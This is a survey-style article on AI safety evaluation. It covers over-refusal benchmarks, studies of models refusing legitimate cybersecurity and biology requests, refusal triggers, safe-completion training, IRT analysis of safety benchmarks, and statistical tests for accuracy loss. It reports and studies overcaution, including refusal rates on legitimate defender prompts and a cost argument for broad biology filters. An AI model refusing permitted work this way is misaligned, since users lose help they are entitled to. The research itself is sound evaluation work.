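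### Tests for over-refusal

A model that refuses everything scores well on a test that contains only harmful prompts. Researchers therefore add harmless prompts that look suspicious and count refusals of those as mistakes.

XSTest, from 2023, contrasts safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer, with unsafe questions in similar words. OR-Bench is much larger, with 80,000 automatically generated harmless prompts of kinds that models often refuse, in ten categories, and a harder subset of them. It also includes toxic prompts, so that a model can't do well overall by answering everything.

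For Scale AI's *Fortress*, experts wrote more than 1,000 adversarial prompts on weapons, political violence and crime, each with a harmless counterpart on a similar topic, such as the history of a crime instead of a plan to repeat it. Each adversarial prompt has a rubric of four to seven yes-or-no questions about what the reply reveals. Three language models answer the questions by majority vote, and the risk score is the average percentage of "yes" answers. Another model checks whether the tested model refused the harmless prompts.

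| Model | Risk score (lower is safer) | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.96 | 21.07% |
| o3 | 16.01 | 7.42% |
| Claude 4 Opus (thinking) | 24.76 | 1.89% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30.41 | 13.16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 61.68 | 1.58% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.39 | 0.49% |

The safest model here refused harmless prompts most often and the riskiest refused them least often, which fits a simple trade-off between safety and over-refusal. But Claude 3.5 Haiku was riskier than Claude 4 Opus and about seven times as likely to refuse a harmless prompt, so some models are worse at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones. Scale AI ranks models by risk alone and shows over-refusal in brackets. Some other indices average refusal and compliance into one number, so readers can't tell whether a model refuses too much or too little.

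Prompts written for tests may not resemble what people ask at work. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 prompts from a US student competition in which teams defend computer systems against professional attackers. All the prompts had a legitimate purpose, so every refusal was a mistake. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%, for an overall rate of 12.2%. By task, the rate was 43.8% for making systems more secure, 34.3% for analysing malicious software and zero for reading logs. These models date from 2024, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

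*AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell et al., 2026) reports that models refused 30.5% of prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other prompts. The paper presents vocabulary as the strongest signal, but its published rates suggest a smaller role. Since the overall refusal rate was 12.2%, only about 5% of the prompts can have contained such words, and they would account for about one refusal in eight. In the paper's own test, the presence of these words and of claims of authorisation predicted refusals only slightly better than chance (an AUC of 0.57). A numerical representation of the whole prompt's meaning reached 0.83, so the models were apparently responding to something broader than a list of words.

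The refusal rate was 21.8% for prompts in which defenders explained that they had permission and 11.6% for the rest. Defenders may mention permission mainly when a request sounds bad, which would produce this difference even if the explanation had no effect. Campbell and colleagues therefore rewrote refused prompts without the explanation, and the refusal rate on those tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence that the explanation itself increases refusals, although some of the fall may be random variation between runs.

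The paper's 12.2% refusal rate includes vague answers and suggestions to consult a professional, which a script identified by searching replies for typical phrases. Campbell's article conflicts with this, describing the same 12.2% as outright refusals, with vague answers in addition.

### Refusal triggers

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, offer an explanation for such mistakes. A harmful training request also contains harmless material. For example, "Explain the steps to break into a locked filing cabinet" includes a polite request for instructions, an office and a cabinet. Training pairs the entire request with a refusal, so the model can also learn to refuse when it encounters the harmless parts, which Xue and colleagues call refusal triggers.

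To test the idea, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from training requests. They then trained a version of Llama 3 that already rarely refused anything. Before training, it refused 3.6% of the cleaned requests. After training on harmful requests alone, it refused all the cleaned ones. When ordinary harmless examples made up most of the training objective, it still refused 71%, but only 45% after GPT-4o had reworded the requests to be much less like the originals. The model therefore refused less often when requests were less like its training data, as expected.

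The usual remedy is to mix in harmless requests paired with helpful answers. Xue and colleagues compared about 22,000 such examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, with 248 examples based on the triggers. All figures in the table are percentages for Llama 3.

| Test | Before training | Alpaca examples | Trigger-based examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths refused (GSM8K) | 0 | 95.75 | 0.99 |
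| Database tasks refused (SQL-1K) | 0.8 | 99.1 | 5.4 |
| Everyday requests refused (Koala) | 5 | 57.22 | 21.11 |
| Hard OR-Bench prompts refused | 16.83 | 99.85 | 59.21 |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 85.71 | 1.36 | 7.95 |

With the Alpaca examples, the share of GSM8K school maths problems that the model answered fell to 4.25%. If refusals count as errors, the model could not score above that, even if it could still solve every problem.

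Safety training does not typically cause such extreme refusal. The same Alpaca recipe made a Qwen model refuse 30% of the maths problems, and reinforcement learning on the Llama model caused no maths refusals. With the trigger-based examples, the model still refused everyday requests much more often than it had at the start, and it answered somewhat more of the harmful requests than with Alpaca. Xue and colleagues detected refusals with keywords, which can miscount borderline replies. Still, 248 well-chosen examples prevented far more over-refusal than 22,000 generic ones, so the safety gain did not require most of those refusals.

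### Safe completions

OpenAI changed what its safety training rewards. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5. Older training taught a model to decide whether a request was harmful and then either comply or refuse. With safe completions, reinforcement learning scores the reply:

reward = helpfulness × safety

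Helpfulness and safety are each scored from 0 to 1, and the two scores are multiplied. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a clear explanation or a safe alternative. In an invented example, dangerous instructions might get 1 × 0 = 0, a bare refusal 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 and a safe overview 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so the model learns to give the overview. This scoring suits dual-use requests, where the same information could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose and the user's intent is unclear.

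Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matched models, one with refusals and one with safe completions, and tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the others. On malicious prompts, its safe replies scored over 1 point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4. Part of this gain comes from the scale, because a bare refusal gets 1 while a useful alternative, which the safe-completion model was trained to offer, can get 3.

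Human reviewers who did not see OpenAI's safety policy provide a more independent check. On 2,000 prompts, mostly about illegal behaviour, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies as safe, compared with 87% for the refusal model. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal model's in 30%, and rated the rest as ties. GPT-5 also beat the older, refusal-trained o3, but those models differ in many other ways.

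GPT-5's remaining mistakes were also less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% for o3. Together, these results are good evidence that a developer can reduce refusals in open-ended conversation without making a model less safe, although OpenAI designed and ran the tests.

Yuan and colleagues did not measure classification accuracy, and safe completions may help less there. A general overview of a virology topic can be useful to a student, but if it responds to a multiple-choice question without choosing a letter, the scoring script will count it as an error, just like a refusal. It will also be harder to identify as a refusal because it contains no phrase such as "I can't help". Evaluators measuring coverage will therefore need to check for a usable answer instead of searching for refusal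 phrases.

### The case for broad filters

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. It argues that the model can outperform experts on some complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user capabilities unavailable elsewhere. Dangerous requests can look like ordinary research, since making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Waiting for a precise filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people with no interest in biology.

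A simple calculation shows why a filter might block requests that are almost certainly harmless. Suppose that wrongly blocking a request costs 1 unit and answering a dangerous one costs M units. If p is the probability that a request is dangerous, blocking is the better choice when

p × M > 1 − p, or p > 1 / (M + 1)

If letting a dangerous request through is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless one (M = 10,000), the filter should block any request with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being dangerous. A fallback justifies blocking even more, because the user gets a weaker answer instead of none. If that makes a mistaken block a tenth as bad, the threshold falls to about 1 in 100,000. On this reasoning, a low GPQA score with refusals counted as failures is an expected downside of the filter.

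The calculation depends on M, which outsiders can't easily check because the evidence comes largely from Anthropic's own assessments. It also assumes that the harm from a mistaken block is small and equal for everyone, though it may be large for a hospital or a laboratory. The August update suggests the first filter was much broader than necessary, since Anthropic decided two months later that most of the biology requests it had been blocking were safe to answer.

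M should include only the harm that a refusal prevents. If an attacker can get the same help from another model, a refusal prevents very little harm but still delays defenders who follow the rules. Campbell and colleagues make this objection about cybersecurity. Their data on 2024 models supports it, because Llama 3.3, which anyone can download and retrain, refused only 6.6% of the prompts. The objection is weaker against a filter on a model with abilities that no freely available model can match, but it becomes stronger as other models approach those abilities.

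## Whether safety and accuracy benchmarks measure separate things

A results table can show a trade-off between safety and accuracy only if its two scores measure different things. If a "safety" test mostly tests reading comprehension, its score will rise and fall with accuracy, and the table will show no trade-off even if the model has become more dangerous. A score that mixes two qualities causes the opposite problem, because a gain in one can hide a loss in the other. Researchers look for both problems by comparing many models' scores.

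### Correlation with general ability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, made an early large comparison of this kind. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, and rescaled each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Principal component analysis then gave them the weighted sum of the 12 scores on which the models differed most. If Bᵢⱼ is the rescaled score of model i on benchmark j, and wⱼ is the benchmark's weight,

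capability score of model i = Σⱼ wⱼ · Bᵢⱼ

This single number captured about 71% of the variance in the 12 benchmarks, so a model that did well on one usually did well on the others. Ren and colleagues then calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark, scoring every safety benchmark so that higher meant safer. A correlation of 1 means the benchmark ranks the models in the same order as the capability score. The capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 0.68 on average. Ren and colleagues treated values below 0.40 as low.

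| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | Rejecting common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Conversation that a judge model rates highly | 0.79 |
| BBQ, clear questions | Answering correctly when the text settles the question | 0.77 |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes | 0.62 |
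| HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get around safety training | −0.31 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not falling back on a stereotype | −0.37 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking dangerous knowledge | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues found that scores on about half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely correlated with capability. A developer could therefore train a larger model and present its higher scores on those benchmarks as safety progress, which the researchers call "safetywashing". Among the ethics benchmarks, scores rose with capability on the test of what models know but not on the tests of how they behave.

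These results describe models from 2024 and earlier, and a sample of only 26 models gives imprecise estimates. The correlation of −0.37 for ambiguous BBQ questions, for example, is compatible with anything from about −0.7 to zero. A high correlation also doesn't prove that a benchmark measures capability, since companies that train the most capable models may also work hardest on safety. For ETHICS and TruthfulQA, however, capability is the simpler and more convincing explanation, because knowledge directly raises scores on both. A low correlation doesn't show that a safety test is good either, since a test scored by coin flips would also have a correlation near zero.

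The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of questions. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, is the average squared difference between a model's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For a model that has the same confidence on every question,

Brier score = (confidence − accuracy)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

and lower is better. A perfectly calibrated model with 60% accuracy gets 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. An overconfident model that claims 100% confidence and is right 90% of the time gets 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10, so it looks better calibrated although it is worse. On MMLU, Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a metric that contains only the calibration term. The Brier score can still be useful for comparing calibration methods on a single model, as long as the model's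 accuracy stays the same.

### Item response theory

Correlations between total scores can't reveal whether the questions inside a benchmark measure different things. Item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for human tests, analyses each question separately. In the standard two-parameter version,

P(model passes item) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a · (θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination. On a safety test, passing usually means giving a safe reply. Difficulty is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of passing, and discrimination is how sharply that chance rises around that point. The software sees only which models passed which items, and it estimates all the abilities, difficulties and discriminations together.

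In this invented example, model A has an ability of 0 and model B an ability of 1.

| Harmful request | Difficulty | Discrimination | A passes | B passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request for bomb instructions | −3 | 2 | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| Vague request about spying on a neighbour | 0.5 | 0.5 | 44% | 56% |
| Phishing email disguised as staff training | 0.5 | 4 | 12% | 88% |

The bomb request doesn't help distinguish A from B, because both almost always refuse it. The phishing request separates them well. The spying request is as difficult as the phishing request but separates them poorly, perhaps because models respond unpredictably to its vague wording.

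Two models with the same accuracy can therefore get different IRT ability estimates, as *Position* (2025), a paper on how evaluations define capability, points out. A model that failed only the spying request and one that failed only the phishing request would both score two out of three, but the first would get a higher ability estimate. This is reasonable for estimating a general tendency but less so for counting harmful replies, since an item that discriminates poorly can still describe a serious harm.

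Item response theory (IRT) can separate models that have nearly perfect scores. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) estimated abilities ranging from 1.19 to 6.06 for the 67 of 77 models that scored above 95% on a set of 1,000 harmful prompts. This improves on ordinary scores less than the range suggests. A score of 95.7% already means about 43 unsafe replies, compared with one for a score of 99.9%, and on every benchmark the IRT ranking had a correlation of at least 0.97 with the ranking by ordinary scores.

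For the question of whether a test mixes two qualities, researchers use a version with several abilities per model:

P(model passes item) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + d)))

Here d sets how easy the item is overall, and a₁ and a₂ set how much it depends on each ability. If half of a benchmark's items depend mostly on θ₁ and the rest mostly on θ₂, its average score mixes the two abilities.

### Safety as more than one ability

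Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected replies from up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. They fitted the two-parameter formula to each benchmark separately, giving each model one ability per benchmark. For the 134 models with complete data, they then used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities that could produce the observed correlations. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two 69% and three 77%.

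The three factors were named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89. Both correlated negatively, at −0.67 to −0.77, with scores on the over-refusal test OR-Bench-Hard. A model that refuses more of everything therefore gains on HarmBench and loses on OR-Bench-Hard. These negative correlations leave about half of the variation unexplained, so strict models differ considerably in how often they refuse harmless requests.

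The truthfulness and refusal strictness factors had a correlation of only 0.01. The contextual harm factor is less certain. It rests on AdvBench and a health benchmark, the only two of the eight benchmarks scored by string matching, so it may partly reflect the scoring method. In a separate analysis of the individual items, one standard criterion also favoured two dimensions, and adding a third improved prediction only modestly. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues therefore treat "at least two" dimensions as the reliable conclusion.

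Given that conclusion, an average of the eight scores is hard to interpret. Five of the benchmarks reward refusing harmful requests and only one is a plain over-refusal test, so a model can raise its average by refusing indiscriminately. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard score makes the average more consistent, but the average then measures strictness and rewards over-refusal. Reporting the scores separately need not require many test items. Rankings based on about ten items, chosen one at a time to suit the model, had correlations of 0.92 to 0.94 with the full rankings on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard.

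### Safety tests that partly measure reasoning

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did not include ordinary accuracy benchmarks, so their factors show how safety scores differ from each other but not how they differ from accuracy. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit research institute Ai2, covers both. It applies multidimensional IRT to the results of 100 open-weight models on 16 benchmarks, six for general reasoning and ten for safety. The analysis did not use these group labels, but it still produced two main dimensions that matched the two groups.

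The table gives some of the correlations between benchmark scores and the two dimensions, without their signs, because the direction of a fitted dimension is arbitrary.

| Benchmark | Usual purpose | General reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Reasoning | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| MATH | Reasoning | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| HarmBench | Safety | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| StrongREJECT | Safety | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| XSTest | Safety and over-refusal | 0.46 | 0.53 |
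| BBQ | Safety (social bias) | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| WMDP | Safety (dangerous knowledge) | 0.89 | 0.21 |

BBQ gives a model a short story and asks a question that invites a stereotype. In one item, a grandfather and grandson try to book an Uber, and the model has to keep track of who did what. A weak model can get this wrong whether or not it is biased against old people. This fits the earlier results of Ren and colleagues, in which scores on the clear BBQ questions correlated with capability and scores on the ambiguous ones did not. A developer who reports one BBQ score beside MMLU is therefore largely measuring reasoning twice, which would make any conflict between fairness and reasoning hard to see.

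WMDP has the opposite problem. It asks about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that could help someone cause harm, and a model's safety score improves when it doesn't give the right answer. Stronger reasoning was therefore associated with lower WMDP safety scores. A table comparing MMLU and WMDP scores will tend to show a trade-off whenever a model learns more science, even if the model refuses every dangerous request. WMDP is still useful for its intended purpose of testing whether a developer has removed or blocked specific knowledge without damaging what else the model knows.

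Overall HarmBench scores tracked safety, but scores on its copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics, tracked general reasoning more closely. The same was true of the harmless prompts in WildJailbreak, but these make up only 250 of its 2,250 prompts, so they have little effect on the average score.

MATH and HarmBench scores correlated with the safety dimension in the same direction, so models that were better at maths tended to be somewhat safer. A simple trade-off between safety and accuracy would predict the opposite. All the models date from March 2025 or earlier, and Ai2 notes that a different set of benchmarks could produce different dimensions.

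### Doubts about the fitted dimensions

IRT comes from human testing, where thousands of people may answer a few dozen questions. Language model studies usually have thousands of questions and perhaps a hundred models. Many of the models are closely related, so their abilities form clusters instead of a bell curve. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, simulated 18,000 such conditions and compared four ways of fitting the IRT formulas. The classical methods could become too slow for large benchmarks, and the faster ones could give unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few models or their abilities did not follow a bell curve.

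Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found the same instability. They split their models into two halves, picked the 25 AdvBench items with the highest discrimination in one half, and fitted the items again in the other. The items kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination. Adding prior assumptions that rule out extreme values raised this to 68%, but the estimates for individual items are still rough. The broad split between refusal and truthfulness is more reliable because it is based on hundreds of items per benchmark.

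*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) stresses that the estimates also depend on which models are tested. Next year's models may all pass a question that only some models pass today, and a correlation can disappear when all the scores are near the maximum.

Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, asked whether the tests in HELM Safety measure a single tendency to refuse harmful requests. On three of the four relevant datasets, scores bunched near the top, with models passing between 92% and 94% of items on average, so these datasets could show little about the question. That left HarmBench, which had results for 81 models on 398 items.

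They hid a fifth of the results, fitted models to the rest and measured how well each predicted the hidden ones. The best model with a single ability gave the actual result a typical probability of about 72%. A model with separate abilities for standard requests, requests with added context and copyright requests reached about 77%, so a single ability was not enough. Copyright differed most from the others. Stewart and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that whether a language model reproduces lyrics depends mostly on what it memorised. The judge may also contribute, since Zhang found that copyright verdicts were the most sensitive to the wording of the judge's instructions.

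Without the copyright items, the advantage of modelling separate abilities shrank to about one percentage point (roughly 75% against 76%). The difference appeared in all five repetitions, so it is probably real, but for most purposes HarmBench without copyright is close to a measure of one thing. The audit's ordinary two-parameter model with one ability also predicted much worse than a simpler model that gives every item the same discrimination. Since the two-parameter model includes the simpler one as a special case, the gap probably comes from the fitting method and not from HarmBench.

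Combining different abilities into a single score can also distort comparisons between companies. When Stewart and colleagues matched OpenAI and Anthropic models on overall refusal ability, the models still differed on 13 items. When they matched the models separately on each kind of request, only one such item remained. The test included just 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models, so it could easily miss real differences, but it shows that a single score can create apparent ones.

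### Differences between models and changes within one

All these correlations compare finished models with each other, so they do not show what happens to one model when a developer trains it to be safer.

| Model | Accuracy | Safe replies |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, before | 60% | 70% |
| Small model, after | 57% | 85% |
| Large model, before | 80% | 85% |
| Large model, after | 77% | 95% |

Across the four rows, accuracy and safety have a positive correlation of 0.59, because the large model is better at both. But safety training lowered each model's accuracy by 3 points. Someone who looked only at the correlation would conclude there was no trade-off.

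Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox, and it occurs in real evaluations of language models. *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026) tested whether a measure of similarity between African languages predicts how well a model trained to find names in one language will find them in another. The correlation was −0.18 when three models were pooled, but between 0.37 and 0.60 within each model. The model with the highest similarity values happened to have the lowest scores overall, which made the pooled correlation negative.

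Correlations between capability and safety also depend heavily on which models a study includes. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety tests for AI agents, found a correlation of −0.45 between capability and its misalignment measure on 21 models. Adding 19 newer models weakened it to −0.16. Within single companies, the correlations were positive at some and negative at others, and averaged close to zero. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a similarly weak correlation, about 0.10, between models' standing with human voters and their safety on its own tests. Training may still link safety and capability when the overall correlation is near zero, since gains at some companies can cancel losses at others.

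Ren and colleagues found that scores on MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, which measure preference, rose with capability across models. But in Feuer and colleagues' study, DPO, a form of preference training, raised models' win rates while lowering their world knowledge. Both results can be true because large models know more than small ones and their answers are also preferred, while preference training can make a given model's answers more preferred without adding to its knowledge.

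The strong negative correlation between HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard reflects how developers have trained their models so far, and doesn't show that safety requires over-refusal. Xue and colleagues' work on refusal triggers suggests that a model can be safe with less over-refusal than the correlation would predict.

Comparing one model before and after training avoids these problems, but a score that combines different kinds of questions can still hide a loss. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) examined whether training a model to be less biased about one characteristic makes it more biased about others. The overall scores showed no such effect, but separating ambiguous questions from clear ones revealed significant losses on ambiguous questions about physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability.

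## How to tell whether accuracy was preserved

Similar accuracy scores with and without a safety method do not rule out a loss of accuracy large enough to matter, and neither does a statistical test that finds no significant difference between the scores. Papers on safety methods often claim that a method makes a model safer without loss of accuracy, and they usually offer one of these results as evidence.

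Researchers make the same kind of claim about compressed models, usually after quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits so that it costs less to run. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original. The researchers never stated in advance how large a loss would count as negligible, and they gave no number at all with ten of the claims. They also did not release item-by-item results for the tasks in question, so outsiders could not check the claims. Singh does not call any of the claims false. Of the 11 with enough information to assess, ten probably rested on tests large enough to rule out a 2-point loss.

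### Standard errors

A test set is a sample of the items that a model could face. If the model gets a share p of n items right, the standard error of its score is

SE = √( p × (1 − p) / n )

and the margin of error at the usual 95% level is 1.96 times that. The table applies the formula to test sizes common in studies of task fine-tuning.

| Test | Score | Items | Standard error | Margin of error |
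|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 accuracy | 95% | 872 | 0.7 points | ±1.4 points |
| Harmful score | 10% | 1,000 | 0.9 points | ±1.9 points |
| AlpacaEval win rate | 50% | 105 | 4.9 points | ±9.6 points |

The difference between two scores is less certain than either score. If two models were tested on separate sets the size of SST2, the margin of error for the difference would be about ±2.0 points. An experiment can therefore clearly show a safety gain, such as a 25-point cut in the harmful score, but fail to detect a 1-point loss of accuracy.

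### When a test finds no difference

*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (Akram, Yenugu and colleagues, September 2026) shows how little a small test can establish. The researchers protected Llama 2 7B with several defences and then trained it on harmful examples. The model protected with Booster still refused 5 of 10 harmful prompts. The model protected with their own method, which combines Booster and Vaccine, refused 2 of the 10.

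Akram and colleagues report that the gap between 50% and 20% is not statistically significant (p = 0.35). Two equally cautious models would produce a gap at least this large about 35% of the time. The 95% interval for the 50% figure runs from 24% to 76%. They estimate that reliably detecting a gap of this size would take about forty prompts per model, and that distinguishing 50% from 40% would take several hundred.

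Concluding that the two defences preserve refusals equally well would be just as wrong, because a test with ten prompts would usually miss a real gap of 30 points. If "no significant difference" counted as proof of equal accuracy, researchers could get that proof more easily by running smaller tests.

### Comparing the same items

A better comparison tests both models on the same items and records how the result on each item changed. In a hypothetical example, accuracy falls from 93% to 92%.

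| 1,000 items | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 900 | 30 |
| Original wrong | 20 | 50 |

Only the 50 items on which the models disagree carry information about which model is better. If the two were equally accurate, each of those items would be as likely to be a loss as a gain. McNemar's test checks this. With b losses and c gains, its statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c)

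which is 100/50 = 2 here and corresponds to a p-value of 0.16. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend an exact version that looks only for losses. It gives the chance of at least 30 heads in 50 coin tosses, which is about 10%, so the loss is not significant by either version.

Pairing also makes the estimate more precise. The standard error of the difference is roughly

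√( flip rate / n )

where the flip rate is the share of items that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. In the example it is √(0.05 / 1,000), or 0.7 points, compared with 1.2 points for two separate tests.

Kübler and colleagues used paired data from about 20,000 items to detect an accuracy drop of only 0.3 points in a compressed model with 70 billion parameters. Their main pooled test gave a p-value of 0.025, but they tested 17 model variants and could expect an occasional false positive. The drop is still probably real, because the same compression clearly lowered the accuracy of a smaller model.

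### Setting a margin beforehand

A non-inferiority test assumes that the new model is less accurate by at least some margin m unless the data rule this out. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) suggests such a test when a new model has advantages that its accuracy doesn't capture, such as lower cost. Greater safety is another such advantage. The evaluator chooses m before seeing the results, then checks whether the lower confidence bound for the change in accuracy is above −m.

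In the example, the change was −1 point and the standard error was 0.7, so the lower bound at the one-sided 5% level is −1 − 1.645 × 0.7, or about −2.2 points. The data rule out a loss of 3 points but not a loss of 2 points, even though the loss was not significant under McNemar's test.

The number of items such a test needs, if the two models are in fact equally accurate, is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × flip rate / m²

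With the 1.645, a model that is worse by m has at most a 5% chance of passing. With the 0.842, an equally accurate model has an 80% chance of passing. Ruling out a 1-point loss when 5% of items flip requires n = 6.18 × 0.05 / 0.01², or about 3,100 items.

| Flip rate | To rule out a 1-point loss | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,240 items | 310 | 140 |
| 5% | 3,100 | 770 | 340 |
| 14% | 8,700 | 2,200 | 960 |

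At a 5% flip rate, the 872 SST2 items can rule out an accuracy loss of about 1.9 points. If the new model is actually half a point worse, ruling out a 1-point loss takes about 12,400 items, because the true loss is only half a point below that limit.

Singh uses this formula for equivalence tests, which must rule out both a loss and a gain of m. Because both parts must pass, two equally accurate models would pass the test about 60% of the time, not the 80% he gives. Reaching 80% would require about 4,300 items instead of 3,100. The one-sided version is enough to test whether accuracy fell.

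He also points out that the number of items a test needs depends on the flip rate, not on how difficult the questions are. MMLU needs almost three times as many items as the harder GPQA for the same margin, because compression typically flipped 14% of answers on MMLU and 4.8% on GPQA. Safety training may well flip more answers than compression does. A developer can measure the flip rate on a few hundred items before deciding how large the main test should be.

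The margin should depend on how much loss users can tolerate, but researchers often choose it for convenience. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) fixed a 2-point margin in advance because its 2,000 items were too few to detect a smaller loss, and it advises a smaller margin where mistakes are serious. For a model with 95% accuracy, losing 2 points means 40% more errors. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) allowed 3 points on 542 coding tasks. At two of the three model sizes it reports, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold, which leaves open whether accuracy was preserved but does not show that the compressed models were worse.

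A loss can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on safety benchmarks with and without scaffolds, the software that lets a model work through a task in several steps. One scaffold lowered safety scores by 0.8 points on average. With about 60,000 scored answers in the whole study, that drop was significant, but it was within the 2-point margin that Gringras had preregistered.

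However, averages over several models can be misleading because opposite changes can cancel out. With a different scaffold, one model's score on a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) fell by 16.8 points and another's rose by 18.8. A developer who plans to release one model needs a result for that model.

### Same accuracy, different answers

Two models can have the same accuracy and still give different answers on many items. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) applied six kinds of quantization to chat models from the Llama 2 and Yi families. On seven benchmarks, accuracy stayed within about 2 points of the original, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped.

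The flips cancelled out, which is surprising because any change to a right answer makes it wrong, while on a question with four options only one of the three possible changes to a wrong answer makes it right. Dutta and colleagues explain that models are less sure of their wrong answers, so a small disturbance changes those more often. One 4-bit version of Llama 2 70B changed 5% of the original's right answers on MMLU and 13% of its wrong ones. Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 items right and loses 5% of them, or 30. If 15% of its 400 wrong answers, or 60, also change and half of those become right, it gains 30 and its accuracy stays at 60%.

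Compressed models with many flips also did worse on MT-Bench, a conversation test scored by GPT-4. Their multiple-choice accuracy had not shown this loss in open-ended writing. The models are old and the test has only 80 questions, but Singh has since confirmed the flips on a much larger scale. Across 1,707 comparisons of compressed and original models, the median flip rate was 12%, more than five times the median change in accuracy. In the 145 comparisons where both models had identical accuracy, the median flip rate was still 7.2%.

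Flips alone do not show that a model got worse. Kübler and colleagues found that 1.3% of answers flipped when they ran the same model again, because tiny rounding errors can change which token comes next. One compressed model flipped 8.7% of its answers with no loss of accuracy. McNemar's test is the better guide to whether accuracy fell, but a high flip rate is still a reason to test the model's writing and to use more items.

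The flip rate also affects how to read equal scores in safety papers. Llama 3 mislabelled 48 of the 872 film reviews both with and without Liu and colleagues' Surgery defence, but these totals don't show whether it mislabelled the same reviews each time. If it did, no answer flipped. If the two sets of errors had no reviews in common, 96 answers flipped (11%), and the data could not rule out a loss of up to 1.8 points.

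### Training runs and judges

These calculations treat each model as fixed, but training the same model again produces a slightly different one. A number called the seed controls the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on two harmless instruction datasets, using five seeds for each combination. In the most extreme case, the model fulfilled between 73% and 82% of 440 unsafe requests, depending on the seed. Some of that range came from randomness in generating the replies. For every combination, the fine-tuned models were substantially more harmful than the starting model, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

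Akram and colleagues had the same problem. When they trained and tested their combined defence again, the model refused 4 of 10 prompts instead of 2, which reduced the gap to Booster from three prompts to one.

Accuracy varies between runs too. Singh compared two quantization methods that use a small sample of text to decide how to round the weights. Drawing a different sample from the same source changed which method had the higher accuracy in 5 of 8 comparisons. On MMLU, this variation was larger than the sampling error from the test items, so adding items would not have solved the problem. If the accuracy difference between two training methods has a standard deviation of 1 point from run to run, an estimate from a single pair of runs has a standard error of at least 1 point, however long the test is. Averaging five pairs reduces the error from run-to-run variation to about 0.45 points.

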